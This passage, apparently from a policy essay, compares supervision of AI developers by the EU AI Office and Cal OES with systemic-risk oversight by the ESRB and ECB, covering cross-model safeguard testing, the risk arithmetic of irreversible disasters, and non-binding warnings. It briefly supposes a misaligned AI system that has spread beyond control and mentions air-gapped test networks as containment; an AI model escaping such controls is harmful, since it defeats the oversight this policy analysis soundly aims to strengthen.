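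AI officials have one advantage over bank supervisors, who can't repeatedly make a bank fail to see how other banks are affected. The AI Office can repeat a test on several developers' models, changing one safeguard each time, to find out which weaknesses the models share. Such tests would reveal less about how the companies and their customers would behave in a real emergency. Predicting that behavior is also the hardest part of a bank stress test.

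Mehta also points out that AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. If the AI Office needed a year to assemble its map, developers might have changed suppliers by then. He adds that a central bank can lend to the financial system in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned AI system that has spread, so prevention matters more.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) extends this argument with a model in which the chance that an irreversible disaster eventually happens depends only on the underlying rate of such disasters, however closely officials monitor the system. For example, a constant 2% risk each year adds up to about 33% over 20 years. Halving the yearly risk reduces the total to about 18%, but detecting the disaster sooner doesn't change the total. Pooled reports help against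 this kind of risk only if officials use them to change how companies build or connect their systems, for instance by requiring test networks that physically cannot reach the internet.

### Warnings that nobody has to follow

The de Larosière report recommended mandatory follow-up to risk warnings and a set date for checking whether the action had worked. The ESRB got weaker powers than the report proposed. Its 2026 warning called for a coordinated response that included AI providers, but did not oblige any of them to reply.

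A non-binding warning can still matter if the people who issue it hold powers in other institutions. The European Central Bank (ECB), whose president chairs the ESRB, separately told the largest euro-area banks to prepare plans against AI-driven cyberattacks by 31 October 2026. The warning may not have caused this request, but the ECB could make demands that the ESRB could not.

The AI Office is better placed than the ESRB in this respect because it receives the reports and supervises the developers. If it found that five companies relied on the same unsafe contractor, it could warn all five and ask each how it had responded. Cal OES has no express power to demand answers, but it could borrow the ESRB's practice by asking developers to act or explain why they hadn't, and state in its yearly report how many didn't reply.
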